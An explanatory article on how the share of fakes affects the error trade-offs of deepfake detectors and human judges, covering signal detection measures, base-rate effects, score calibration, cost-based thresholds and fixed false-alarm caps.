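# Setting thresholds for deepfake detectors and human judges as the share of fakes changes

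## Prevalence, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Deepfake detection means telling genuine images, videos, recordings and texts from ones that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. Software does much of the detection for banks that screen phone calls, social media companies, and universities that check essays. Moderators, teachers, editors and ordinary viewers also make these judgments. What counts as a fake depends on what the judge, human or machine, has to find. A bank looks for cloned voices, for example, and universities may disagree about whether an essay polished by a chatbot is fake.

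A judge can make two kinds of error: calling a real item fake, or letting a fake pass as real. How often each happens depends on the judge's skill, on how much evidence the judge needs before answering "fake", and on the prevalence (or base rate) of fakes, which is their share of incoming items. Prevalence varies widely from place to place. In *SoK*, a 2024 survey of deepfake datasets, Layton, Tucker and colleagues used fraud benchmarks to estimate it at one call in 1,074 for a typical call centre, and assumed one image in two for known fake-news sites. Prevalence also changes over time, and someone then has to decide whether the judge should need less evidence to answer "fake", more, or the same amount.

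### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most detectors output a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence that an item is fake. Items that score above a threshold count as fake, and those below it count as real. Researchers often leave the threshold at 0.5, though 0.5 is not inherently the right choice.

A fake above the threshold is a hit, and a fake below it is a miss. A real item above the threshold is a false alarm, and a real item below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is hits divided by all fakes, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all real items. Medicine calls the hit rate "sensitivity", and "specificity" is one minus the false-alarm rate. Psychologists use "sensitivity" for something else, so the plainer terms avoid confusion. A false alarm becomes a false accusation when someone acts on it, for example against a student or a photographer.

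Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on the ratio of fakes to real items, as long as the fakes and the real items each look the same as before. Statisticians use the term label shift for a change in prevalence alone, and textbook calculations about prevalence assume that this is the only kind of change.

For text, the false-alarm rate is unusually easy to measure, because nearly everything written before chatbots is human work. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) runs its detectors over web pages from 2019 to 2021, where every flag is a false alarm. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does the same with essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. GPTZero, a commercial detector, sorts essays into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human" and attaches a confidence level. Its false-alarm rate on these essays is very low when only a confident "AI"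 result counts as a flag. The rate on the same essays rises about tenfold when "Mixed" and lower-confidence results also count.

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces hits. When Layton and colleagues raised the threshold of RawNet2, a detector of fake speech, from 0.5 to 0.99, its false-alarm rate fell from 36.2% to just under 1%, and its hit rate fell from 95.9% to 53%.

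### Two overlapping bell curves

Signal detection theory explains why the two rates move together. It places each item on a horizontal axis according to the strength of the evidence that it is fake, increasing to the right. Real items form a bell curve along this axis, and fakes form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some genuine photographs look odd and some fakes look real. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate is the share of fakes to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items to the right of it. Both rates therefore rise as the line moves left and fall as it moves right.

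Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the peaks for real and fake items are two standard deviations apart. With the threshold half a standard deviation above the peak of the real items, the hit rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate is 30.9%. Moving the threshold to the peak of the fakes lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.3%, but half the fakes are then missed.

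Two numbers describe the picture. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the point where the curves cross:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the first of the two settings above, z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. In the stricter setting z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.023) is −2. That gives a d′ of 2 again, but c is now +1. A negative c means a judge who answers "fake" readily, and a positive c means a reluctant one. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses this.)

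The theory proved useful because it separates skill from willingness. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 radiologists were disturbed that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, until they learned that part of the difference was how readily each one called an image abnormal. Human judges of fakes differ in the same way. Their c can also drift without any instruction as targets become rarer, while d′ stays roughly constant, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found with coloured dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

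The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes with the threshold even though the overlap stays the same. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to check this assumption, so a d′ calculated from one published pair is a rough estimate.

The overlap also limits how low the errors can go. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard proof for text that when human and AI essays are equally common, the best possible detector has an average error of half the overlap between the two distributions. If the peaks are two standard deviations apart, this error is about 16%. A better algorithm can get closer to that minimum, and a longer text may lower it, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

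### The ROC curve and the equal error rate

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a judge, shown one fake and one real item side by side, picks out the fake. The area is 0.5 for a judge who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an area of about 0.92.

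The area under the ROC curve is a popular headline figure, but it doesn't show how a detector performs at a particular threshold. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on videos that had circulated on social media in 2024. The area was 0.822, but with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes.

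Speech researchers prefer the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the point on the ROC curve where the share of real items flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Layton and colleagues found it in about 90% of speech deepfake datasets, and in about half of them it was the only measure. It is convenient because researchers can rank all the detectors by one number. But they find the threshold behind it afterwards, using labels that show which items are fake, and people screening live calls don't have those labels.

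Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a leading speech detector that had an equal error rate of 0.21% on its home benchmark. They kept the threshold that went with that figure and ran the detector on a different collection of recordings, where it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech as fake. The equal error rate on the new collection was 11.2%, and judged by that alone the detector would seem worse but still usable. It could still rank the recordings fairly well, but the old threshold was wrong for them.

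### Predictive value and the base-rate fallacy

Hit and false-alarm rates describe what happens to an item whose nature is already known. Someone holding a verdict has the opposite problem, and wants the chance that the verdict is right. That chance is the predictive value, and it follows from counting. Let π be the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N items, πN are fake and the judge flags HπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are real, and the judge flags F(1 − π)N of those. The share of flagged items that really are fake is therefore

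πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

which is Bayes' rule. By the same count, a "real" verdict is right with probability (1 − π)(1 − F) / [(1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − H)].

Odds make the calculation shorter. The likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict, H/F, is how many times more probable that verdict is for a fake than for a real item. Multiplying the odds that an item is fake before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it. A detector with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a ratio of 80. If one item in a hundred is fake, a "fake" verdict raises the odds from 1:99 to 80:99, which is about a 45% chance that the item is fake.

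The same detector (d′ about 3.2, c about +0.7) gives the following results on 10,000 items. Hits, misses and false alarms are whole-number averages.

| Prevalence | Fakes | Hits | Misses | False alarms | "Fake" verdict is right | "Real" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 7.4% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 44.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 89.9% | 97.8% |
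| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 10 | 99.9% | 35.5% |

The base-rate fallacy is mistaking a low false-alarm rate for a low chance that the verdict is wrong. Axelsson (1999) brought the point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that network attacks are so rare compared with ordinary traffic that the false-alarm rate limits what a detection system can achieve. In Schnell's classroom example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of them along with 495 human essays, so about 16% of its accusations are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its accusations are correct.

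The worst case is Layton and colleagues' call centre, where about four of 4,400 calls a month are deepfakes. The detector with the best equal error rate in their comparison, 4.1%, catches all four but also flags 1,182 genuine callers, so roughly one flag in 300 is right. A cruder detector, with an equal error rate of 25.5%, catches two of the four but has a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, so it flags only about 390 genuine callers. (The paper prints 38, which is inconsistent with its own predictive value of 0.47%.) The comparison is a little unfair to the better detector, which ran at the default threshold of 0.5, where its false-alarm rate was 26.9%. At its equal-error threshold, it would still have caught nearly every fake and flagged about 180 genuine callers, but only about one flag in 50 would have been right.

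Accuracy alone doesn't show how a detector's errors are split between real and fake items. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a single image detector and an ensemble on 2,000 face images, half of them AI-made. Both were 94.7% accurate, but the single detector flagged 7 of the 1,000 real faces as fake and the ensemble flagged 66. If 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. (The real and fake images had different compression settings, which may have inflated both systems' results.) Accuracy is even more misleading on test sets that are mostly fake. Layton and colleagues put the evaluation set of ASVspoof 2021, a standard speech benchmark, at about 97% fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 97%.

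### What happens as fakes become more common

Warnings about the base-rate fallacy nearly all concern rare fakes, but the table also shows what happens as fakes become common. With the threshold fixed and both error rates stable, false alarms fall from about 100 to 10 because there are fewer real items to misclassify, and a "fake" verdict becomes almost certain to be right. Misses rise from 2 to 1,800. At 90% prevalence, nearly two-thirds of the items that pass as real are fake, so a "real" verdict is unreliable.

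The table holds the total at 10,000, so each added fake replaces a real item. Often, though, fakes add to the real material, as when many generated images appear alongside an unchanged number of photographs. The number of false alarms then stays the same.

False accusations multiply only if something besides the prevalence changes. The operator may lower the threshold to catch more fakes. If fakes go from 1% to 10% of items and the operator of the table's detector accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, the hit rate climbs from 80% to 97% and false alarms go from 99 to 900, provided the two bell curves hold. The same worry may lead the operator to scan more material, and ten times the items at the same mix produce ten times the false alarms. Or the detector may become less accurate, as Zhou and Wang's did on new recordings. These changes can easily accompany a rise in fakes, which is probably why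 people expect more fakes to mean more false accusations, but each is separate and has its own remedy.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People who argue about thresholds often say that a detector is, or isn't, "calibrated", and they can mean two quite different things.

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the items scoring 0.8 are fake. Calibration holds only for a given prevalence. Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". If that score was calibrated on a collection that was half AI, it means odds of 49 to 1, which come entirely from the essay because the starting odds were even. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-made, the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 99, or about a 33% chance that the essay is AI-made.

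Calibration of this kind has little to do with how well a detector tells fakes from real items. The best single detector in the face test by Singh and colleagues had a near-perfect area under the ROC curve of 0.996, yet its scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.127 on average. A simple rescaling with two fitted parameters cut that difference to 0.032 without changing the area. Zhou and Wang prove that any rescaling that keeps the items in the same order leaves the whole ROC curve unchanged. Calibration can also fail when prevalence stays the same. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a correction fitted on face-swapping programs that the detector handled well and then left unchanged. Its average error was 0.033 on the programs the detector was good at and 0.451 on those where it did little better than guess.

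The other meaning concerns whether the threshold suits the present mix of items and the present consequences of each kind of error. Speech researchers measure this separately. ASVspoof 5, a recent round of the field's main challenge, assumes that 5% of items are fake and assigns a weight to each kind of error, according to *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026). One of its measures is the weighted error at the best possible threshold. Another is the weighted error at a threshold set beforehand, and *QBFF* (2026) treats the gap between the two as the loss from setting the threshold in advance. That loss can be large. In tests of *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, the better of two detectors had a weighted error of 0.417 at the preset threshold. Refitting its scores on a separate development set reduced this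 to 0.224. The refitted error on the development set itself was 0.047, so much of the benefit did not carry over to new data.

Calibration can mean that a detector's scores match observed frequencies or that its threshold is well placed, and a detector can have one without the other. Scores that match frequencies perfectly are no help if the threshold stays at 0.5 where a false accusation does far more harm than a miss. A threshold can also be well placed on scores that can't be read as probabilities (Zhou and Wang carried over a threshold of 4.97). When prevalence changes, scores that used to match the frequencies necessarily stop matching them, but whether the threshold should also move is disputed.

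One position is that a "fake" verdict should require less evidence as fakes become more common. Signal detection theory has a formula for setting the threshold from the prevalence and how serious each kind of error is. A second position is to cap the share of real items that may be wrongly flagged, perhaps at one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and hold the threshold there however many fakes arrive. A third is to drop the single pass-or-fail threshold and have detectors report the strength of the evidence, or leave doubtful items undecided until a person has looked at them.

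## The case for moving the threshold as fakes become more common

The argument for moving the threshold begins with one item and the two ways of being wrong about it. Suppose a moderator has watched a video and puts the chance that it is fake at q. The answer "fake" is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the mistake has some cost, Cf (the cost of a false alarm). The answer "real" is wrong with probability q, at a cost of Cm (the cost of a miss). On average "fake" does less harm whenever q × Cm is larger than (1 − q) × Cf, which comes to

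q > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% chance that the video is fake. If a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, the cut-off is 90%.

Prevalence is missing from that formula only because q already contains it. The odds that an item is fake are the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by the odds before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Putting this into the inequality leaves a rule about the evidence alone. Call the item fake when

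likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [Cf / Cm]

With equal costs and one fake in a hundred items, the threshold β is 99, so the judge should answer "fake" only if the evidence is at least 99 times as probable for a fake as for a real item. β falls to 1 when half the items are fake and to 1/99 when 99 in a hundred are. At 1/99, the judge should answer "fake" unless the evidence is more than 99 times as probable for a real item as for a fake. No other rule based on the same evidence has a lower average cost.

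Signal detection theory turns β into a position for the threshold. If the curves for real and fake items are normal and equally wide, the likelihood ratio at a point x standard deviations to the right of where they cross is e raised to the power d′x. Setting that equal to β and taking logarithms gives

c = ln(β) / d′

Because d′ is in the denominator of the formula for the best c, a poor judge has to move the threshold further than a good one. When fakes go from half of all items to 99%, the best c falls by about 1.1 for a judge with a d′ of 4 and by about 3.6 for one with a d′ of 1.29.

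Researchers in several fields use this rule. Charles Elkan set out the probability version for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and the people who run speaker-verification tests build it into their scoring. The best argument for it is that keeping the same threshold as fakes become more common changes how heavily the two errors are weighted. Suppose a platform chose its threshold when 20% of uploads were fake and it thought the two errors equally bad, so that β was 4. If fakes rise to 80% of uploads and the threshold stays the same, a β of 4 is right only if a false alarm is 16 times as bad as a miss. The harm of each error hasn't changed, so the platform is using a weighting that it never chose and probably wouldn't defend.

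### What the rule asks of a weak judge

People are weak judges of deepfake video. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, measured a d′ of 1.29 for people judging short, silent clips of faces. The clips came from a 2019 dataset, but newer results are similar. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants caught 282 of 390 fakes and wrongly flagged 82 of 390 real videos, for a d′ of about 1.4.

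The table applies the rule to a judge with a d′ of 1.29 who treats both errors as equally bad. The last three columns count errors in 1,000 videos for a judge who follows the rule, one who keeps c at 0, and one who always gives the more common answer without looking.

| Prevalence | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors, best c | Errors, c = 0 | Errors, same answer always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
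| 5% | +2.28 | 5% | 0.2% | 49 | 260 | 50 |
| 20% | +1.07 | 33% | 4% | 167 | 260 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | 74% | 26% | 260 | 260 | 500 |
| 80% | −1.07 | 96% | 67% | 167 | 260 | 200 |
| 95% | −2.28 | 99.8% | 95% | 49 | 260 | 50 |

At 20% prevalence the rule makes the judge reluctant. Two-thirds of the fakes get through, but so few of the 800 real videos draw a false alarm that total errors fall by more than a third. (People do not go this far unprompted. The participants of Josephs and colleagues moved less than half the distance when only 20% of the clips were fake.)

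The same arithmetic leads to the rule's hardest problem when 80% of videos are fake. The judge flags 96% of the fakes but also 67% of the real videos, so someone who posts a genuine video is more likely than not to be told it is fake, only because so many other people are posting fakes. In 1,000 videos, moving the threshold from c = 0 adds 81 false alarms and prevents 173 misses. That is worthwhile if the two errors are equally bad, but few people think that accusing an honest person is no worse than missing a fake. When 5% or 95% of videos are fake, a judge following the rule gives the more common answer almost every time, and makes only about one fewer error per 1,000 videos than a judge who always gives it.

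### Charging more for a false accusation

Defenders of the rule reply that the problem is the assumption of equal costs. If wrongly accusing someone is much worse than missing a fake, Cf should be larger, which raises β and moves the threshold back to the right. The next table keeps prevalence at 80% and raises Cf, the cost of a false alarm, for the judge with a d′ of 1.29 and for a much better one with a d′ of about 3.2, like the detector that catches 80% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

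| Cost of a false alarm, in misses | Hits, d′ 1.29 | False alarms, d′ 1.29 | Hits, d′ 3.2 | False alarms, d′ 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 67% | 98% | 13% |
| 4 | 74% | 26% | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 47% | 9% | 90% | 3% |
| 35 | 15% | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.1% | 72% | 0.5% |

The reply works, in the sense that a high enough weight on false alarms brings their rate down to any level. But it also makes the weak judge much less useful. At a weight of 35, the false-alarm rate is 1% and 85% of the fakes pass. At 100, the weak judge lowers the weighted total of errors by only about 1% compared with letting everything through, whereas the better judge lowers it by about 60%. On this view, the rule is right in both cases, and it implies that nobody should rely on the weak judge for accusations.

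However, the false-alarm rate still rises with the share of fakes if the weight given to a false alarm relative to a miss stays fixed. If a false alarm is treated as 100 times as bad as a miss, β returns to 1 when about 99% of items are fake, and the weak judge again flags 26% of real items. Increasing the weight only makes this happen at a higher prevalence. A defender of the rule can answer that at 99%, only 100 of every 10,000 items are real, so the judge makes 26 false alarms while catching more than 7,300 fakes. Whether that answers the objection depends on whether one counts the total harm, as the rule does, or the risk to each honest person. The rule is also only as reliable as the estimates of how much harm false accusations and missed fakes do, and making those estimates is a separate and difficult problem.

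### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

A software detector often outputs a score that looks like the probability q. If the score is that probability for the current stream, the operator can apply the first form of the rule directly, with a fixed cut-off of Cf/(Cf + Cm). But a detector learns its probabilities from a training set, so its scores depend on the share of fakes in that set. Elkan gave a formula for replacing the training share with another one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker also gave one in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), along with a procedure for estimating the new share from unlabelled scores.

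The correction has two steps. If s is the score and p is the share of fakes in the training set, dividing the score's odds by the training odds recovers the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Multiplying that by the new odds, p′/(1 − p′), gives the odds that the item is fake at the new prevalence p′. Written as one formula, the corrected probability is

s′ = s(p′/p) / [s(p′/p) + (1 − s)(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

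Suppose a detector's training set was 90% fake, and it gives a recording a score of 0.9. The score's odds of 9 to 1 match the training odds, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The score is no evidence either way, and in a stream with 5% fakes the corrected probability that the recording is fake is 5%. A score of 0.99 has a likelihood ratio of 11. With that score, the recording has a 37% chance of being fake if 5% of the stream is fake, and about a 1% chance if the share is one in 1,074, the call-centre rate in Layton and colleagues' survey.

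An operator can account for a change in prevalence by adjusting either the scores or the threshold, but adjusting both would count the change twice. The threshold stays at Cf/(Cf + Cm) if the probabilities have been corrected for the new prevalence, but it has to move if the operator uses uncorrected scores or likelihood ratios.

This argument assumes label shift, under which the likelihood ratio for a given recording is the same in the new stream as in the training set. If new generators come into use as fakes become more common, the formula gives the wrong result. The scores must also be calibrated probabilities, and the raw outputs of neural networks often aren't.

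### Training mixes in Layton and colleagues' survey

The training share matters in practice because deepfake datasets contain so many fakes. Layton and colleagues compared 23 speech, 14 video and nine image datasets with 15 collections of network traffic that researchers use to test intrusion detectors. The network collections are mostly harmless traffic with a few attacks, whereas the deepfake datasets are mostly fake in every medium, with the highest share in speech, at about 88%. No dataset came with a statement of what prevalence it was meant to represent.

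The survey's researchers then retrained several speech detectors on sets that were 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% fake, adding real recordings to change the proportions, and ran them on nearly 150,000 real recordings. RawNet2, the detector whose threshold they also varied, wrongly flagged 54.4% of these when its training data was 90% fake and 0.09% when it was 25% fake. On the standard test set, which is about 97% fake, adding real speech made the detectors worse because they caught fewer fakes.

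Layton and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a training mix similar to the mix it will meet, but the correction formula suggests that moving the threshold may be a simpler remedy. If a detector trained on 90% fakes gives a score of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, so at the default threshold it flags some recordings whose evidence points towards "real". After training on 25% fakes, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. Fewer false alarms together with fewer hits is the pattern a stricter threshold would produce, and an operator can tighten the threshold without retraining the detector.

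The change in training mix probably explains only part of the fall from 54.4% to 0.09%, which is a shift of 3.2 standard deviations. If RawNet2's d′ is a little over 2, as its published rates imply, the change in mix should have shifted the threshold by about 1.6 standard deviations. The added real speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and the all-real test included a different portion of it. RawNet2 may have learned to recognise audiobooks as well as to flag less often.

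### Bad detectors or badly placed thresholds

The better of two thresholds for RawNet2 also depends on prevalence. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 removed nearly all its false alarms, but also almost half its hits. Layton and colleagues calculate that when about one recording in a thousand is fake, this change raises the share of flagged recordings that are fake from 0.26% to 4.9%.

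The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a deepfake than to check a genuine caller needlessly. In the call centre, with about four deepfakes among 4,400 monthly calls, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would spare some 1,550 genuine callers a false flag each month and let through nearly two more deepfakes. The higher threshold is better unless one missed deepfake is worse than about 880 needless checks. If a tenth of the calls were fake, the break-even would drop to about seven checks, and if half were fake, to less than one. A bank that considers a missed fraud as bad as 100 needless checks should therefore use 0.99 today and 0.5 if a tenth of its calls become fake.

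The survey's second scenario leads to the same conclusion. It applies an image detector at two settings to 500 real and 500 fake images from known fake-news sites. One setting has a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the other has 83% and 0.01%. The stricter setting has a slightly higher predictive value. Layton and colleagues prefer the looser one, which catches 450 fakes instead of 415, because neither would be expected to flag even one real image and a false flag here only prompts a reader to check a picture. Their choice depends on how common fakes are and how serious each kind of error is, although for the call centre they also suggest setting a maximum false-alarm rate first and ranking the detectors that meet it.

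Their headline comparison doesn't do this. In it, only about one in 300 flags from the detector with the best equal error rate is right (one in 333 in the abstract), and a much simpler detector has a higher predictive value at every prevalence. But both ran at a threshold of 0.5, where the first detector's false-alarm rate was about three times the simpler one's 8.8%.

The ranking of the two detectors reverses once their thresholds are comparable. If the two bell curves hold and both detectors are set to flag 8.8% of real speech, the better one catches about 98% of fakes and the simpler one fewer than half. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the figures are about 87% and 16%. If the operator instead applies the rule and counts a missed deepfake as 100 times as bad as a needless check, the better detector catches three or four of the four deepfakes each month and flags about 34 genuine callers, so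 roughly one flag in 11 is correct. These figures depend on the far tail of the curve for real speech, where the normal approximation is least reliable. The earlier result of one in 333 was mostly due to the threshold. One in 11 is still low because fakes are rare and the detector is imperfect.

A similar doubt applies to two of the survey's baseline detectors, which have nearly the same equal error rate (25.5% and 22.9%). At a threshold of 0.5, the first catches 44% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 8.8%, and the second catches 95% with a false alarm rate of 42%. Layton and colleagues cite them as evidence that the equal error rate hides differences in performance. In signal-detection terms, most of the difference comes from where the threshold falls relative to each detector's scores, with a criterion (c) of about +0.75 for the first and −0.70 for the second.

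A d′ of 0 doesn't always mean that a detector's scores fail to separate real videos from fakes. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports a d′ of 0 for the video detector MesoNet, with an "implausibly extreme" criterion (c) of −6.36. A likely explanation is that MesoNet flagged every video, real and fake. Both rates would then be 100%, which gives infinite z-scores, so programs usually substitute a value slightly below 100%. A value one ten-billionth lower gives exactly the reported d′ and c. If so, MesoNet's threshold was below all of its scores, and only a measure that uses every threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve, could show whether those scores separate real videos from fakes.

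### The detection cost function

Speaker-verification researchers, who test whether speakers are who they claim to be, have built the rule into their scoring. Their usual measure is a detection cost function, which multiplies each error rate by the cost of that error and by the share of items on which it can occur, then adds the results. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) describes a version with a third term, because a bank's voice check can wrongly accept synthetic voices as well as human impostors.

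The evaluators of fake speech came to this late. ASVspoof, the main series of challenges, ranked detectors by equal error rate in 2015 and 2017. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, argued that this figure didn't reliably predict how well a detector would work alongside a speaker-verification system, and found that some rankings changed when they scored the two together by cost. Stand-alone detectors kept the equal error rate as their main measure until ASVspoof 5. Its organisers, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, replaced it with

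cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

where β is the same quantity as in the rule. (They use the two error names the other way round, so that a "miss" is a genuine voice that the system rejects. The formula here keeps to the usage of the earlier sections.) They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. That makes β (0.95/0.05) × (1/10), or 1.9. A false alarm costs a tenth as much as a miss, but there are 19 genuine recordings for every fake, so the false-alarm rate ends up with nearly twice the weight of the miss rate. In terms of probability, the system should reject any recording that is more than 1/11, or about 9%, likely to be fake.

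The function also addresses one of Layton and colleagues' complaints. About 80% of the recordings in the challenge's test set are fake, but one error rate is calculated over only the fake recordings and the other over only the real ones, so the organisers can measure both on that set and then weight them as if 5% of recordings were fake.

They report the cost both at the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data and at the one theory prescribes in advance, here a likelihood ratio of 1.9. A system that accepts every recording scores 1.0 because it misses all the fakes and has no false alarms.

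Among the 2024 teams allowed to use outside training data, the winner had an equal error rate of 2.6% and a cost of 0.075 at its best threshold, but a cost of 1.0 at the prescribed one. Fourteen of the 34 entries in that group scored 1.0 in the same way. Their outputs ran from 0 to 1, and the prescribed threshold was about −0.64 on the organisers' logarithmic scale, so every recording passed. The third-placed team had slightly worse discrimination, with a best cost of 0.094, but it had rescaled its scores into likelihood ratios, and its cost at the prescribed threshold was 0.138. At the assumed prevalence of 500 fakes in 10,000 calls, the winner's system would have let through every fake, while the third-placed system's errors would have done as much harm as about 69 missed fakes.

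The follow-up by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, comes closest to a direct test of moving the threshold with prevalence. They kept the costs the same and varied the assumed share of fakes from 0.1% to 99.9%, recalculating the prescribed threshold each time. Over much of that range, the winning system did no better than a dummy that accepts or rejects everything. The third-placed system stayed well below the dummy's cost, close to the best that any rescaling could achieve. Converting the winner's scores from probabilities to log-odds, a one-line formula, removed most of its disadvantage. If a detector's scores are good likelihood ratios, its operator can adapt it to any prevalence by changing only β. However, they assumed label shift, because they changed only the weights on fixed error rates.

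Converting to log-odds is not always enough. The toolkit *WeDefense* also applies the prior correction described above, which accounts for the ratio of real to fake speech in the training data. With that correction alone, its weaker detector had a cost of 0.887 at the prescribed threshold, not much better than accepting everything. Refitting the scores on labelled development data lowered the cost to 0.723, and the better detector improved by more. The adjustment for prevalence was correct for both detectors, but the probabilities used in it were poor.

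*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) presents a commercial detector with an equal error rate of 0.14% and a cost of 0.0036 at its best threshold and 0.0064 at the prescribed one. These costs are far lower than those from 2024, but the comparison is loose because the 2024 challenge restricted the teams' training data. Setting the threshold in advance still nearly doubles the cost, though it remains very small. At the assumed prevalence, a cost of 0.0064 is equivalent to about three missed fakes, or 32 false alarms, in 10,000 calls. The paper has only equal error rates for rival commercial detectors, between 0.38% and 0.79% for the best four, and these don't show how well any of them would perform at a threshold chosen beforehand.

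The organisers assumed the function's 5% share of fakes and tenfold cost rather than measuring them. With the same costs and the call centre's rate of one fake in 1,074 calls, β would be 107 instead of 1.9. If half the calls were fake, it would be 0.1.

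## The case for a fixed ceiling on false accusations

An operator can cap the share of real items flagged as fake without knowing how common fakes are or how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Moving the threshold with prevalence requires both numbers.

### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the rule in 1933 for testing hypotheses. Applied to detection, it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a ceiling, written α, and uses the threshold with the highest hit rate among those that do so. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, as the cost rule does. The two rules therefore rank items in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold. The cost rule sets it from prevalence and costs, while the Neyman–Pearson rule uses only the scores of real items.

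*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, gives an example with two bell curves two standard deviations apart. When the two classes are equally common, the threshold that minimises errors gives 16% false alarms. When the class to be caught becomes twice as common as the other, that threshold drops and false alarms rise to 25.7%. A threshold that caps false alarms at 5% does not move, but it catches 64% of the target class in both cases, while the error-minimising threshold catches 84% in the first and 91% in the second.

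Researchers who study AI-written text often report the hit rate at 1% false alarms, which applies this rule with α at 1%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, makes it the main measure because false accusations raise fairness concerns and because the area under the ROC curve can hide a hit rate close to zero. *AEyeDE* (2026) calls false accusations "unacceptable" in academic and forensic work. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, ran five widely downloaded, English-trained detectors on Kazakh text. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged up to 81.4% of human passages. With the thresholds reset for 1% false alarms, none caught more than 1.3% of AI passages, about what flagging at random would achieve.

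### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, turned the rule into a procedure for institutions. A school or publisher first chooses a "policy cap", the largest false-alarm rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap on relevant human text and compares the miss rates. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* adds a final check that the remaining miss rate is acceptable. A 1% cap means the same for any detector, but a cut-off score of 0.5 may not, because detectors score text on different scales.

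Jabarian and Imas tested the procedure on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on AI versions of them from four models. The table shows the share of passages from one of those models, Claude Opus 4, that each of three commercial detectors missed.

| Cap on false alarms | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% |
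| 0.5% | 0.35% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

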